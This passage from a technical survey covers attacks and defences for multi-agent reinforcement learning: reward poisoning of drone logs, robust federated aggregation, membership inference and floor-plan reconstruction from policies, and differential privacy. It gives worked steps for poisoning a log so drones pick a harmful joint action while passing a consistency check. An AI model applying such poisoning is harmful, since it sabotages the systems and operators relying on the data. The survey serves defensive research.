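Agent 1 now appears to do better with A in both columns (10 to 5 and 7 to 6), and agent 2 with B in both rows (11 to 10 and 6 to 5). Each drone reasons correctly from its log, so agent 1 chooses A, agent 2 chooses B, and the team earns 0. With 100 records of each pair of actions, the attacker has changed a quarter of the log by a total of 100 × (7 + 11) = 1,800 points. Because the firm's drones share one reward, checking that the two copies match would catch this. The attacker could pass that check by writing 11 in both copies, which would bring the total change to 2,200 points.

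The attack is possible because the value of A to one drone depends on what the other does. The attacker steers the team away from (A, A) without changing the high reward recorded for it. One false reward draws drone 2 to B, and the other keeps drone 1 at A after drone 2 moves.

Attacking the agents together can also require smaller changes to the data than poisoning each agent's data as if it learned alone. Wu and colleagues show this with a second game, in which the attacker wants both agents to do X.

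| | Agent 2 does X | Agent 2 does Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does X | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 does Y | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

X earns each agent one point more than Y whatever the other agent does, so the attacker does not need to change any rewards. Suppose the log has 90 records of each mixed pair and 10 each of (X, X) and (Y, Y). An attacker who ignores the other agent's action would change rewards needlessly, because X earned agent 1 an average of (10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.2 in the log, while Y earned it (90 × 2 + 10 × 0)/100 = 1.8.

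The joint attack can require much more poisoning in a large group, because the action chosen for each agent must be the best response to every combination of the other agents' actions. If each agent has four actions, there are 4 × 4³ = 256 combinations to cover per state in a team of four and about 2.6 million in a team of ten. Wu and colleagues prove that for some datasets the minimum amount of poisoning grows exponentially with the number of agents. An attacker who knows more about how the agents learn could aim for an ordinary equilibrium instead, which might require less poisoning.

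Standard software can quickly find the attack that changes the rewards least, because the problem is a linear program. But the attacker can only alter existing records, so it needs the log to cover every joint action in every state. It also needs many records of each, because careful learners treat estimates from few records as uncertain, and the harmful action has to look better even after they allow for error. A large, complete log is therefore the easiest kind to poison reliably, although the firm has good reasons to want one. Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for several agents learning from stored data when they wrote.

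### Learning an equilibrium from corrupted records

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, developed defences for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as a drone against a jammer. The attacker inspects the dataset and replaces a fraction ε of the records. In the hardest version, it can change the states, actions, rewards and next states. The learner must then find a pair of policies close to an equilibrium. Its error is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply, which is zero at an exact equilibrium.

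The size of the error depends on data coverage, meaning which situations and actions appear in the data. For four drones with four actions each and a single state, the main kinds are:

- uniform coverage, in which all 256 joint actions appear;
- unilateral coverage, in which an equilibrium appears along with every change that one drone could make alone, or 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 joint actions;
- equilibrium coverage, in which only the equilibrium itself appears.

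A single agent can learn from records of a good policy, but for several agents, records of an equilibrium alone are not enough, even when none of the data are poisoned. If every record shows two drones keeping right, nobody can tell whether one of them would gain by keeping left, and therefore whether keeping right is an equilibrium. Learners need something close to unilateral coverage, which means data that also cover what happens when any one agent deviates while the others follow the equilibrium.

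An attacker can destroy coverage by replacing every record of a rare action. If ε is 1% and the log has 10,000 records, the attacker can replace 100. If only 80 records show a drone keeping left, it can replace them all.

The defence works backwards from the last stage of the game. At each stage it estimates the value of every joint action by robust regression, which limits the influence of outliers. It then makes a deliberately low estimate and a deliberately high one, and takes each player's policy from the estimate that is pessimistic for that player. The table gives the part of the error bound due to corruption, without constants and logarithms. H is the number of stages, and d is the number of features that describe a state and joint action.

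| Coverage | What the attacker may change | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, even after the attack | Anything in a record | H²dε |
| Unilateral, even after the attack | Rewards and next states | H²dε |
| Unilateral, but only before the attack | Anything in a record | H²d^(3/2)√ε |
| The same, if no record's features are all close to zero | Anything in a record | H²d³ε |

The rest of the bound shrinks as the log grows, but this part doesn't. Nika and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an error of at least on the order of Hdε in some game, so no algorithm can improve on the linear dependence on ε.

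The square root makes a large difference when ε is small. At 1% corruption, √ε is 10%. For a game with ten stages, 20 features and returns between 0 and 10, ignoring the missing constants, the bounds in the first two rows are informative only if the attacker has corrupted less than 0.5% of the data. The third requires less than one corrupted record in 800,000, and the fourth less than one in 80,000. Actual errors may be much smaller than these worst cases, but a firm couldn't rely on the guarantees if 1% of its log were corrupted.

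The firm would also need to know ε, unless its data has uniform coverage. Nika and colleagues show that with only unilateral coverage, no algorithm can, in every game, both learn well from clean data and cope with an unknown amount of corruption. A firm rarely knows how many records an attacker has altered, so it would have to assume a high upper limit and accept more cautious policies.

### Corrupted preferences

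Sometimes nobody can write down a sensible reward, so people compare trajectories instead. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the defence to such data and to any number of agents. Each record contains two trajectories and, for each agent, a label showing which is better for that agent. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, an agent's label favours the first trajectory with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the agent's return from the first trajectory minus its return from the second. If two delivery rounds return 18 and 16, about 88% of honest labels favour the first. The attacker may flip the labels or replace the trajectories in a fraction ε of the records.

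The learner first estimates each agent's rewards with a method that leaves out the labels that fit worst. It uses these rewards to estimate the values of policies, then picks the joint policy that seems to give agents the least incentive to deviate. With uniform coverage, the error from corruption is almost proportional to ε. With unilateral coverage, it is proportional to √ε, and nobody yet knows whether another method could improve on that. The almost linear rate also omits a factor of at least e^H, which is about 22,000 for an episode of ten steps.

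Neither procedure is practical to run. Both search through every joint policy, and the Nash equilibrium they look for is intractable to find in general games. Nika and colleagues therefore offer a third procedure, which looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a shared plan, possibly a random one, that no agent would gain by abandoning before it learns its own part. For example, a signal could tell two drones either to both keep right or to both keep left. The procedure needs only unilateral coverage, has the same √ε rate, and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. However, the drones may need a common signal in flight, which an attacker might read. The work is entirely theoretical so far, with experiments left for later.

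### Combining updates when one is false

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent computes an update to the shared policy from its own trajectories and sends only that update to a server. The server combines the updates and sends out a new policy. A firm with drones in many cities could learn from all of them without collecting their camera footage.

Suppose five drones report how much to change one weight of the policy, and the reports are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −20.

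- The mean is −3.2, so the weight moves a long way in the wrong direction.
- The median is 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three, which gives about 0.97.

When a server averages agents' updates, a single false update can move the mean by any amount. Robust aggregation limits the effect of a few false updates by replacing the mean with a rule such as the median or trimmed mean. The server has to see each update separately to apply such a rule, which conflicts with privacy methods that hide individual updates.

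*Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules for combining agents' updates. It limits how far each rule's combined update can lie from the average of the honest updates, as a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. For N agents, f of them compromised, the limit is Δ · f/(N − f) for the trimmed mean and Δ · N/(2(N − f)) for the median, where Δ grows with the number of weights up to a ceiling set by the number of honest agents. With one compromised agent in a hundred, the limits are 0.01Δ and 0.51Δ. The median's limit is Δ/2 even when no agent is compromised, because the median leaves out most of what the honest agents report.

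Another rule averages the N − f updates that are closest together. Its limit of 2f/(N − f) does not include the factor Δ, but finding those updates is NP-hard, so the rule is impractical for large groups.

With the better rules, Ganesh and colleagues prove that when f of N agents are compromised, the number of trajectories each agent needs is proportional to 1/N + f²/N², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 agents, this sum is 0.01 when all are honest, 0.02 when ten are compromised and 0.10 when 30 are. About √N compromised agents double the number of trajectories each agent needs. The guarantee is about how close the policy's return comes to the best possible, and it assumes that the policy network is flexible enough to represent good behaviour.

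### A filter for policy updates

The first federated method with a proof that it withstands compromised agents came from Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current policy to all K agents.
2. Each agent collects B trajectories and returns a gradient, the direction in which a change to the policy would raise its return.
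3. The server marks a gradient as a candidate if it lies within a distance T of more than half of all the gradients.
4. It picks the candidate closest to the candidates' average as a reference.
5. It averages all the gradients within T of the reference and drops the rest.
6. It uses this average, along with a few trajectories that it collects itself, to improve the policy.

The method assumes that an honest gradient never lies further than σ from the true one. Two honest gradients therefore lie at most 2σ apart, and T = 2σ keeps them all. Averages over many trajectories usually lie closer together, so the server first tries the tighter value

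T = 2σ√(V/B), with V = 2 log(2K/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance that some honest gradients lie further apart. With ten agents, 100 trajectories each and δ = 0.0002, T is about 0.96σ, less than half the wider limit. If too few agents pass, the server goes back to 2σ.

For the five reports above, let σ be 0.1 and T be 0.2. The four honest reports lie within 0.2 of one another, but no other report is that close to −20, so the server drops it and averages the rest to get 1.0. The trimmed mean was slightly off because it also discarded an honest report.

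Fan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps every honest gradient and that any false gradient it lets through is within 3σ of the true one. The number of trajectories each agent needs, relative to an agent training alone, is then proportional to K^(−2/3) + α^(4/3), where K is the number of agents and α is the fraction compromised. Ignoring constants, ten honest agents each need 0.22 times as many trajectories as a lone agent. If three of the ten are compromised, the figure rises to 0.42, and adding more agents while 30% remain compromised cannot bring it below 0.20.

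The experiments used three simulated control tasks, with three of ten agents compromised. The compromised agents sent random numbers, acted at random, or sent the correct gradient multiplied by −2.5. On the hardest task, a running robot, each attack made ordinary federated training worse than training alone, and the random actions prevented any learning. With the filter, the group did about as well as ten honest agents. Fan and colleagues then designed colluding attackers who knew the filter and sent gradients about 3σ from their estimate of the true gradient, but these attackers did only slightly more damage.

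The guarantee is only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, which may be far from the best policy. Ganesh and colleagues object that it relies on a condition nobody can verify in practice, and that a server collecting its own trajectories can create privacy problems.

### Doing without a trusted server

A server is a single point of failure, since an attacker who takes it over controls every agent's policy. In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024) train agents without a server. Each agent collects the others' gradients, combines them by robust aggregation and updates its own copy of the policy.

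Without a server, a compromised agent can send different gradients to different teammates, so the honest agents' copies of the model drift apart. To limit this, the agents end each iteration with several rounds of averaging agreement, in which they exchange weights and bring them closer together. Each round at least halves the largest distance between the copies held by a large set of honest agents, so ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. In every round, each agent must send its full set of weights to all the others, which takes 156 transmissions for 13 agents. The method also requires that less than a quarter of the group be compromised, compared with less than half when there is a trusted server.

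In tests on two simple tasks with three of 13 agents compromised, the group learned almost as fast as an honest group and faster than a lone agent. The proof does not establish this advantage over a lone agent when high accuracy is required. To halve the remaining gradient, a lone agent using the same basic method needs about eight times as many trajectories, while the bound for a group with a fixed share of compromised members rises sixteenfold.

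### Sharing value estimates

Two papers from autumn 2026 apply robust aggregation to Q-learning, in which agents keep a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. When honest agents base their reports on little data, those reports can differ widely, which makes false reports harder to tell from honest ones. In both methods, each agent therefore gathers a large batch of experience before it reports, and the server makes one update per batch. This brings the honest reports closer together, and the number of reports grows only logarithmically with the numbers of agents and samples.

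*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) presents the simpler method, Robust Fed-Q. It assumes that every agent can sample the result of any action in any state at any time, as in a simulator. The server sorts the agents into buckets, averages the reports in each and takes the median of the averages, so one lying agent can distort only one average. With a sixth report of 1.0 added to the five above, the buckets might be (0.9, 1.0), (1.1, 1.0) and (−20, 1.0). Their averages are 0.95, 1.05 and −9.5, and the median is 0.95.

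Robust Async-Fed-Q, from Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, allows agents to learn from ordinary trajectories, which show the result of one action at a time. Its server uses a trimmed mean. If a lone agent's error after T samples is 1, then the error bounds for N agents with a compromised share α, ignoring constants, are

- 1/√N + √α for Robust Fed-Q;
- 1/√N + α for Robust Async-Fed-Q.

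With ten compromised agents in a hundred, these come to 0.42 and 0.20. Both errors shrink towards zero as each agent collects more data, even if the same agents stay compromised. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error proportional to α/√T, and their method comes close to this limit. However, the constants can be large. The bound for Robust Fed-Q contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^2.5, which is 100,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

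Robust Async-Fed-Q can also handle agents that each see only part of the environment, as long as enough agents can report on each state and action. If only two drones fly over the harbour and one sends false reports about it, the server has no majority to rely on.

### Lies that pass and honest reports that don't

An attacker can do lasting damage with false reports that look like honest variation. Late in training, the correct changes to a weight are small. Suppose four honest drones report −0.08, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, which average 0.02, and a fifth falsely reports −0.1. The median of the five is −0.02 and the trimmed mean is about −0.013. Fan and colleagues' filter, with T = 0.2, keeps all five reports and averages them to −0.004. All three rules move the weight in the wrong direction, even though none of the reports looks suspicious. Larger batches help by narrowing the range of honest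 reports, but they take more flying time.

The same rules can exclude an honest agent whose environment differs from the others'. If four drones work inland and report about 1.0, while a fifth works on a windy coast and truthfully reports −2, the filter always discards the fifth report, and the shared policy never learns to handle the wind. To include the coastal drone, the server would have to accept reports about three points away from the others, which would also allow a dishonest agent's reports to be wrong by that much. Fan and colleagues assume that all agents are alike and list this as a limitation. Jordan and colleagues make the same assumption.

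No aggregation rule works when a majority of agents are compromised. If three of the five drones report −20, the median is also −20. When exactly half the agents lie consistently, the server sees two groups of equal size and cannot tell which is honest.

### When the agents share one environment

Most results on federated reinforcement learning assume that agents don't affect one another while they learn. Fan et al. and Ganesh et al. both assume that every agent acts in its own copy of the environment. Both methods by Maity and Mitra require the agents' data to be statistically independent. In these models, a compromised agent can send a false report but can't change what the others experience.

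That describes drones in different cities better than four drones over the same city. In the earlier example, the gap between two towers is worth −6 on average to a drone when another occupies it four times in five, while the detour is worth +2. If a compromised drone occupies the gap that often during training, the three honest drones each measure −6 and report it truthfully. The compromised drone also reports −6, so every aggregation rule accepts that figure. The fleet learns to take the detour, and unless it explores the gap again, it will keep doing so after the compromised drone has gone.

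Adding more honest drones wouldn't correct the mistake. Federated learning benefits from more participants because independent errors cancel out, but here all the drones make the same error. Honest agents can also send conflicting updates to a shared policy. If half the fleet has learned to keep right in the gap and the other half to keep left, averaging their updates may send every drone down the middle.

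The work on corrupted datasets allows for agents that affect one another, but it assumes that the attacker has falsified only a limited share of the records. It does not cover the case where a compromised drone influences most of the records and all of them are accurate.

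## Limiting what training reveals about the data

Agents that share updates keep their raw trajectories private, but the policy they train can still reveal information about that data. Someone who obtains the policy, or only observes its actions, can try to infer the trajectories it was trained on. The main defence is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise during training. It protects people well when thousands of them each contribute a little data, but protecting the data of four drones that observe and react to one another is harder.

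### Recovering a floor plan from a policy

If the firm trains a drone inside a customer's warehouse and later releases the policy, an outsider could reconstruct much of the building from it, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *How You Act Tells a Lot*. They had noticed that a trained agent kept to its old route even after they removed the obstacles it used to avoid, because it had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate.

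Their attack only asks the policy what it would do in various positions. It runs as follows:

1. Generate random candidate maps.
2. Train a new agent on each map.
3. Score each map by how often its agent acts like the released policy.
4. Keep the best maps, recombine and alter them, and repeat.

The agents in the test sensed only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. For 20 floor plans of seven by seven cells, the attack recovered 95.83% of cells from agents trained by policy gradient, or all but about two cells per plan, compared with 68.55% for random search. It recovered 89.55% from agents trained with DQN, a method that yields only one preferred action per situation, compared with 61.31% for random search. A policy-gradient agent reveals the probability of every action, so the attacker learns more from each query. Knowing the reward, the location of the goal and design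 rules such as walls one cell thick also helped the attacker considerably.

In a second attack, the outsider has a list of possible training environments and wants to know which one the firm used. Pan and colleagues trained "shadow" policies in each candidate environment and recorded how well they did in all the others. A classifier then matched the released policy to one of these patterns. It was right 81% to 94% of the time in four simulated control tasks, compared with 11% to 20% for guessing. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies trained to cope with many environments should leak less, but they did not test this.

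### Finding out whose data went in

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. For the courier firm, a correct inference could confirm that a certain customer had a delivery on a certain day.

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker only the sequences of actions that a trained policy produces. The attacker trains its own agents on data it knows, then uses them to train a classifier that judges whether a recorded trajectory was part of a policy's training data. In three simulated walking and running tasks, the classifier was right more than 84% of the time for single trajectories and more than 97% for batches. Accuracy rose with episode length and fell when they shuffled the steps in the classifier's training data,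 so the order of actions matters. Some of the accuracy may come from recognising the exploration policy that collected a whole batch, which would be a less personal leak than recognising one trajectory.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions appear to be even more exposed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned models that control such robots on half of a set of demonstrations and kept the other half for comparison. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training example (a member) above a random held-out one (a non-member), so 0.5 is guessing. For single steps with the OpenVLA model, comparing the model's action with the recorded one gave an average AUC of 0.92. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack found 70% of members. For whole trajectories,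 an attack that used only the smoothness of the robot's movements, without the recorded actions, reached an AUC above 0.99. These models learned by imitation, often with many passes over a small dataset, so the figures may be too high for policies that learn by trial and error.

Language models do leak information about their training data after reinforcement learning, though they leak less. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on problems with checkable answers. This training rewards whatever successful responses the model produces, so there is no fixed text to memorise. The test instead measures how much the success rate on a prompt changed, and how far the responses shifted, between the version before this training and the released model. The AUC was about 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for tool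 use. The test needs the released model's weights, and it weakens on problems the earlier version could already solve, because training changed little there. Standard regularisation gave only limited protection.

An attacker can use a membership test to reconstruct training data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) gives a general method for doing this, which is to run the test on a set of candidates. For example, an attacker with a list of 500 addresses could draw up a plausible flight to each and see which flights the test flags.

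### The promise of differential privacy

Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Any output of the procedure would have been almost as likely if one unit of data had been different. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds that limit.

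The definition limits what any attacker can learn. Suppose an observer is initially 50% sure that a customer's data was in the training set. Leaving δ aside, after seeing the policy the observer can be at most 62% sure if ε is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 99% if it is 5. With ε at 0.5, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 1.65% of members, whereas Peng and colleagues found 70%. The protection also holds after any further computation on the output that doesn't use the original data.

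### What counts as one unit

A value of ε means little until the firm says what one unit of data is.

| Unit | What it hides | What it can leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One position or sensor reading | The rest of the flight |
| Trajectory | One delivery round | A customer's habits over many rounds |
| User | Everything about one customer | Facts common to many customers |
| Agent | Everything one drone recorded | What other drones recorded about the same places |

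Protection for a small unit weakens as the secret spreads over more units. If ε is 0.1 for each trajectory and a customer appears in 20 of them, the guarantee for that customer weakens to ε = 20 × 0.1 = 2. The warehouse's floor plan is an extreme case because it shapes every trajectory flown there. Hiding any one trajectory doesn't protect the floor plan, so to protect it the firm would have to treat all the data from one warehouse as a single unit.

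Choosing the unit is harder with groups of agents. One parcel can affect the trajectories of all four drones if the others make way for the one carrying it. Counting each drone's record as a separate unit would then overstate the customer's protection fourfold. Counting the whole team's round as one unit is safer but requires more noise.

### Who adds the noise

Differential privacy is too strict for an agent that gives advice while it learns. It would require a drone's instructions to be almost the same wherever the drone is, but they have to depend on its position. Joint differential privacy relaxes this requirement. Changing one user's data may change that user's own instructions by any amount, but it may only slightly change the probability of the instructions that everybody else receives. Even if all the other users pool their instructions, they can learn little about that user.

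Joint privacy relies on a trusted learner that sees the raw data. Under local differential privacy, each user instead adds noise before sending anything, so that any two possible trajectories would produce a given report with almost the same probability. An intruder who takes over the learner then finds only noisy reports. The local version needs far more noise in total because each user's noise must protect that user on its own. Encrypted computation is a middle option in which a server adds up reports that it cannot read.

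### How much noise

Suppose each agent reports a number between 0 and 1, and the learner publishes the sum. One agent can change the sum by at most 1, which is called its sensitivity, Δ. The Gaussian mechanism adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

a formula that holds for ε below 1. With Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this is √(2 × 11.74)/0.5, or about 9.7.

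The noise in the sum does not depend on the number of agents, so it affects the average less as the group grows. The table gives the typical error in the average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents | A trusted learner adds noise once | Every agent adds its own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.42 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 3.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

With 1,000 agents and a trusted learner, the noise hardly matters. With ten agents, it is as large as the whole range of possible answers, and with the firm's four drones, it obscures the result. The firm would need about a million drones to get an error of 0.01 with local noise. Noise of this size also makes false reports harder to detect.

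Updates to a neural network have no natural size limit, so their sensitivity is unbounded. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) clips each contribution to a maximum length and then adds noise, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. It also limits how far each update can move the policy, and reports that the right balance between this limit and the noise gives good performance.

### Privacy loss adds up

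Training releases many results from the same data, and an attacker can average out noise that is drawn independently for each one. The simplest bound on the total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from each release. For a hundred releases, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this gives ε = 50 and δ = 0.001, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

This rule is too pessimistic for Gaussian noise. Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *DPMAC*, use a tighter one, Rényi differential privacy, for messages between agents. With sensitivity 1, the total after k releases is

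ε = kα/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

where α can be any number above 1, so one picks the value that makes ε smallest. With σ = 9.7 and δ = 0.00001, one release gives ε = 0.5, as before. A hundred releases give about 5.5 instead of 50, and 10,000 give about 103.

To keep the total privacy loss from a hundred releases to 0.5, the learner must add ten times as much noise to each. The error for 1,000 agents then rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per release. In general, the noise must grow with the square root of the number of releases. Using a random sample of the data for each update reduces the privacy loss, because any one record is usually absent from the sample.

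### Learning a two-player game in private

*Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Qiao and Wang, 2024) applies these ideas to two-player zero-sum Markov games. In each of K episodes, a new pair of users plays for H steps, and a central learner recommends both users' actions. The unit of data is the pair's whole trajectory. Qiao and Wang describe their results as the first on differential privacy for several learning agents.

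Their learner never plans from the true record. It works from noisy counts of how often each pair of actions occurred in each state, and of which state came next. Each episode has five steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each next state from the noisy counts.
2. Compute a high and a low estimate of the value of every pair of actions, by adding and subtracting a bonus.
3. Find a coarse correlated equilibrium, using the high estimate for the player who wants a large score and the low estimate for the opponent.
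4. Let the pair of users play it.
5. Update the counts through the privacy mechanism.

The bonus makes rarely tried actions look attractive to both players, so they explore them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it contains the terms

√(variance/Ñ) + H·S·E/Ñ,

where Ñ is the noisy count, S is the number of states and E is the largest likely error in a count. The first term covers ordinary uncertainty from limited data. The second covers the privacy noise, so the players keep exploring an action until its count is large compared with the error. Because noise can make counts negative or inconsistent, a small linear program first repairs them, and the learner adds a margin so that no count is likely to be too low.

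The learner has to update the counts after every episode, and adding fresh noise to each running total would waste the privacy budget. With a trusted learner, Qiao and Wang instead add noise to blocks of episodes. The total after seven episodes, for example, is the sum of a block of four, a block of two and a single episode. In a run of 1,000 episodes, each episode falls into only about ten blocks, so E stays near H/ε. For local privacy, every pair adds noise to its own counts before sending them. These errors accumulate, and E grows to about H√K/ε.

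Regret here is the amount that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, summed over all episodes. With A and B actions for the two players, the bounds have these parts, again without constants and logarithms:

| Source of regret | Total over K episodes | Example, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | √(H³SABK) | 0.057 |
| Joint privacy | H³S²AB/ε | 0.064 |
| Local privacy | H³S²AB√K/ε | 640 |

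The example has ten steps, 20 states, four actions each, ε = 1 and 100 million episodes. Joint privacy adds a fixed total of 6.4 million to the regret, so its effect matters less as training continues. Local privacy multiplies the regret permanently. Its bound of 640 per episode is uninformative because the regret in one episode can't exceed 10, and it becomes informative only after about 400 billion episodes.

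Actual performance could be much better than these worst cases. Qiao and Wang prove that joint privacy must add at least HS(A + B)/ε in some game, which is 1,600 in the example. Nobody knows where the true minimum lies between 1,600 and 6.4 million. Qiao and Wang attribute the gap partly to estimating every transition explicitly, and they suggest methods that learn action values directly as a next step.

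Counting every combination of actions also makes the privacy term grow quickly as drones are added. With four actions per drone, extending the same counts from two drones to the firm's four would make the term at least 16 times larger. These proofs also apply to opponents, whereas the firm's drones cooperate.

Three papers from 2026 extend private reinforcement learning in other directions. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* uses function approximation instead of tables of counts, which are impractical for large problems. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* lets an adversary set the rewards, which is a crude way to represent other agents. According to *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private*, the random noise that one method already uses for exploration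 also provides joint privacy.

### Adding noise to messages

Agents can also leak information through the messages they send each other while they work. Zhao and colleagues introduce their approach with a counting game in which every agent holds a bit, 0 or 1, and the team wants to count the 1s. To protect its bit, each agent has a probability p = 2/(e^ε + 1) of replacing it with the result of a coin toss. For ε = 1, p is 0.54.

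Suppose 30 of 100 teammates hold a 1. On average, 0.46 × 30 + 0.54 × 50, or about 41, will report a 1. A receiver that uses this count uncorrected overestimates by about 11. A receiver that knows p can subtract the 27 1s expected from coin tosses and divide by 0.46, which gives 30 on average. The correction removes the bias but leaves a typical error of about 10. With only three teammates, the typical error is 1.7 on a count that runs from 0 to 3.

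DPMAC does the same with neural networks. Each agent has a sender that turns its observation and action into the mean and spread of a distribution, then draws a message from that distribution. The sender caps the message's length and adds Gaussian noise for privacy. Because the noise is present throughout training, the sender can learn to add less randomness of its own, and the receiver can learn how much to rely on the message.

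Zhao and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, including one in which three predators chase two faster prey. They compared DPMAC with two existing communication methods, to which they added the same noise, and with MADDPG, whose agents don't communicate. At ε = 0.1, both existing methods did worse than MADDPG, while DPMAC did better than MADDPG in two tasks and about as well in the third. At ε = 0.01, DPMAC's performance in the predator task dropped clearly.

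Private communication should be compared with no communication, which leaks nothing through messages and uses no bandwidth. By that comparison, private communication gave the team no measurable benefit in the third task. If strong noise does not hurt performance, the agents may have learned to ignore their messages.

The noise in these results protects the messages of one step at a time. Protecting a whole episode multiplies the variance of the noise by the number of steps, so the 40-step predator task needs about six times the standard deviation. With that much noise, not communicating gave the best result in the predator task at ε = 0.1, and DPMAC almost failed to learn the task at ε = 0.01. Even then, the privacy guarantee is for a single transition in an agent's trajectory. The proof also assumes that each message draws on a random sample of transitions and goes to a random sample of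 teammates. In the published algorithm, every message uses the current observation and goes to all teammates, so a firm that wanted the stated ε would have to check that its own version samples as the proof requires.

Teammates can also compete over privacy, because an agent that protects its privacy first leaves its teammate less room to do the same. In the two-agent counting game, each agent has a fixed number set by how much it values privacy over accuracy, and its best p is that number minus the other agent's p. If the number is 0.6 for both agents and one chooses a p of 0.5, the other's best p is 0.1.

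### Plans that need less information

A team can also reduce how much it depends on messages. *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning* (Chen, Hawkins et al., 2023) studies agents whose dynamics are known to a trusted planner, which gives them policies in advance. At each step, the agents tell one another their positions but sometimes report a false one. Every false path is physically possible, so a teammate can't detect a false report by looking for impossible movements.

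In the main test, two agents have to pass each other through two narrow corridors without colliding. A plan designed only for success worked 99% of the time with truthful messages but 13% of the time with private messages at ε = 1. Chen and colleagues then penalised the plan's total correlation, which is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of their joint behaviour. The new plan succeeded 92% of the time with private messages, about 3% less than with truthful ones.

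The penalty's effect can be seen in a small example. If two drones toss one coin to decide who takes which corridor, each drone's choice has one bit of entropy and so does the pair's, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If drone 1 always takes the left corridor and drone 2 the right, all three entropies are zero, and so is the total correlation. This fixed rule avoids collisions just as well, without communication between the drones. MIR3's penalty on reacting to history limits sabotage in much the same way.

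The approach also worked in a test with four servers that had to schedule their repairs, where success stayed above 87% at the strongest privacy setting. Chen and colleagues note that some tasks may have no good plan with low dependence. The privacy guarantee is also weaker than the stated ε suggests. In the corridor test, that ε covers paths that differ in at most three positions, so for two 30-step paths that differ at every position, ε is ten times as large.

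### When a teammate's reaction gives the secret away

All of these guarantees cover particular outputs, such as a policy, a set of recommendations or a message. But agents in a shared environment also see what the others do. Chen and colleagues assume that agents observe neither each other's actions nor whether the team succeeded. In Qiao and Wang's games, both players see each other's actions. Joint privacy protects a pair of users from all the other pairs, but not the two users from each other.

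An action that depends only on noisy messages reveals no more than the messages do, because further computation can't undo the noise. But a drone's actions can also depend on what it sees through its camera. Suppose drone 1 usually flies through the gap between the towers when it carries medicine from the clinic, and seldom otherwise. Drone 2 takes the detour when it sees drone 1 there. Over many rounds, drone 2 detours 90% of the time when drone 1 has a clinic parcel and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so drone 2's route reveals information about drone 1's cargo.

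Somebody who watches only drone 2 can use its detours to infer whether a parcel came from the clinic. If one parcel in ten comes from the clinic, a single detour raises the probability that this one did from 10% to 50%. If the same customer has a regular delivery at that hour, a second detour raises it to 90%. The ratio of 9 between the two detour rates corresponds to ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. This ε stays at 2.2 even if drone 1's messages have an ε of 0.1, because the information never passed through a message. Software agents can leak in the same way, for instance when a refund agent's decision reveals the contents of a medical note that the agent never quotes.

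The firm could treat drone 2's movements as an output and make them private too. For ε = 0.1, the two detour rates could then differ by at most about 5 percentage points, as with 52.5% and 47.5%. Drone 2 would have to choose its route almost without regard to drone 1, and would often fly into an occupied gap. It could avoid both the collision and the leak by always taking the detour, but in the earlier example that earns only 2 points each time, while an empty gap is worth 10.

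## Combining privacy with protection against poisoning

Robust aggregation compares the agents' updates, so the server has to see each one. Privacy methods either hide the individual updates or obscure them with noise. A firm that wants both privacy and protection against poisoning therefore can't simply use the two defences together.

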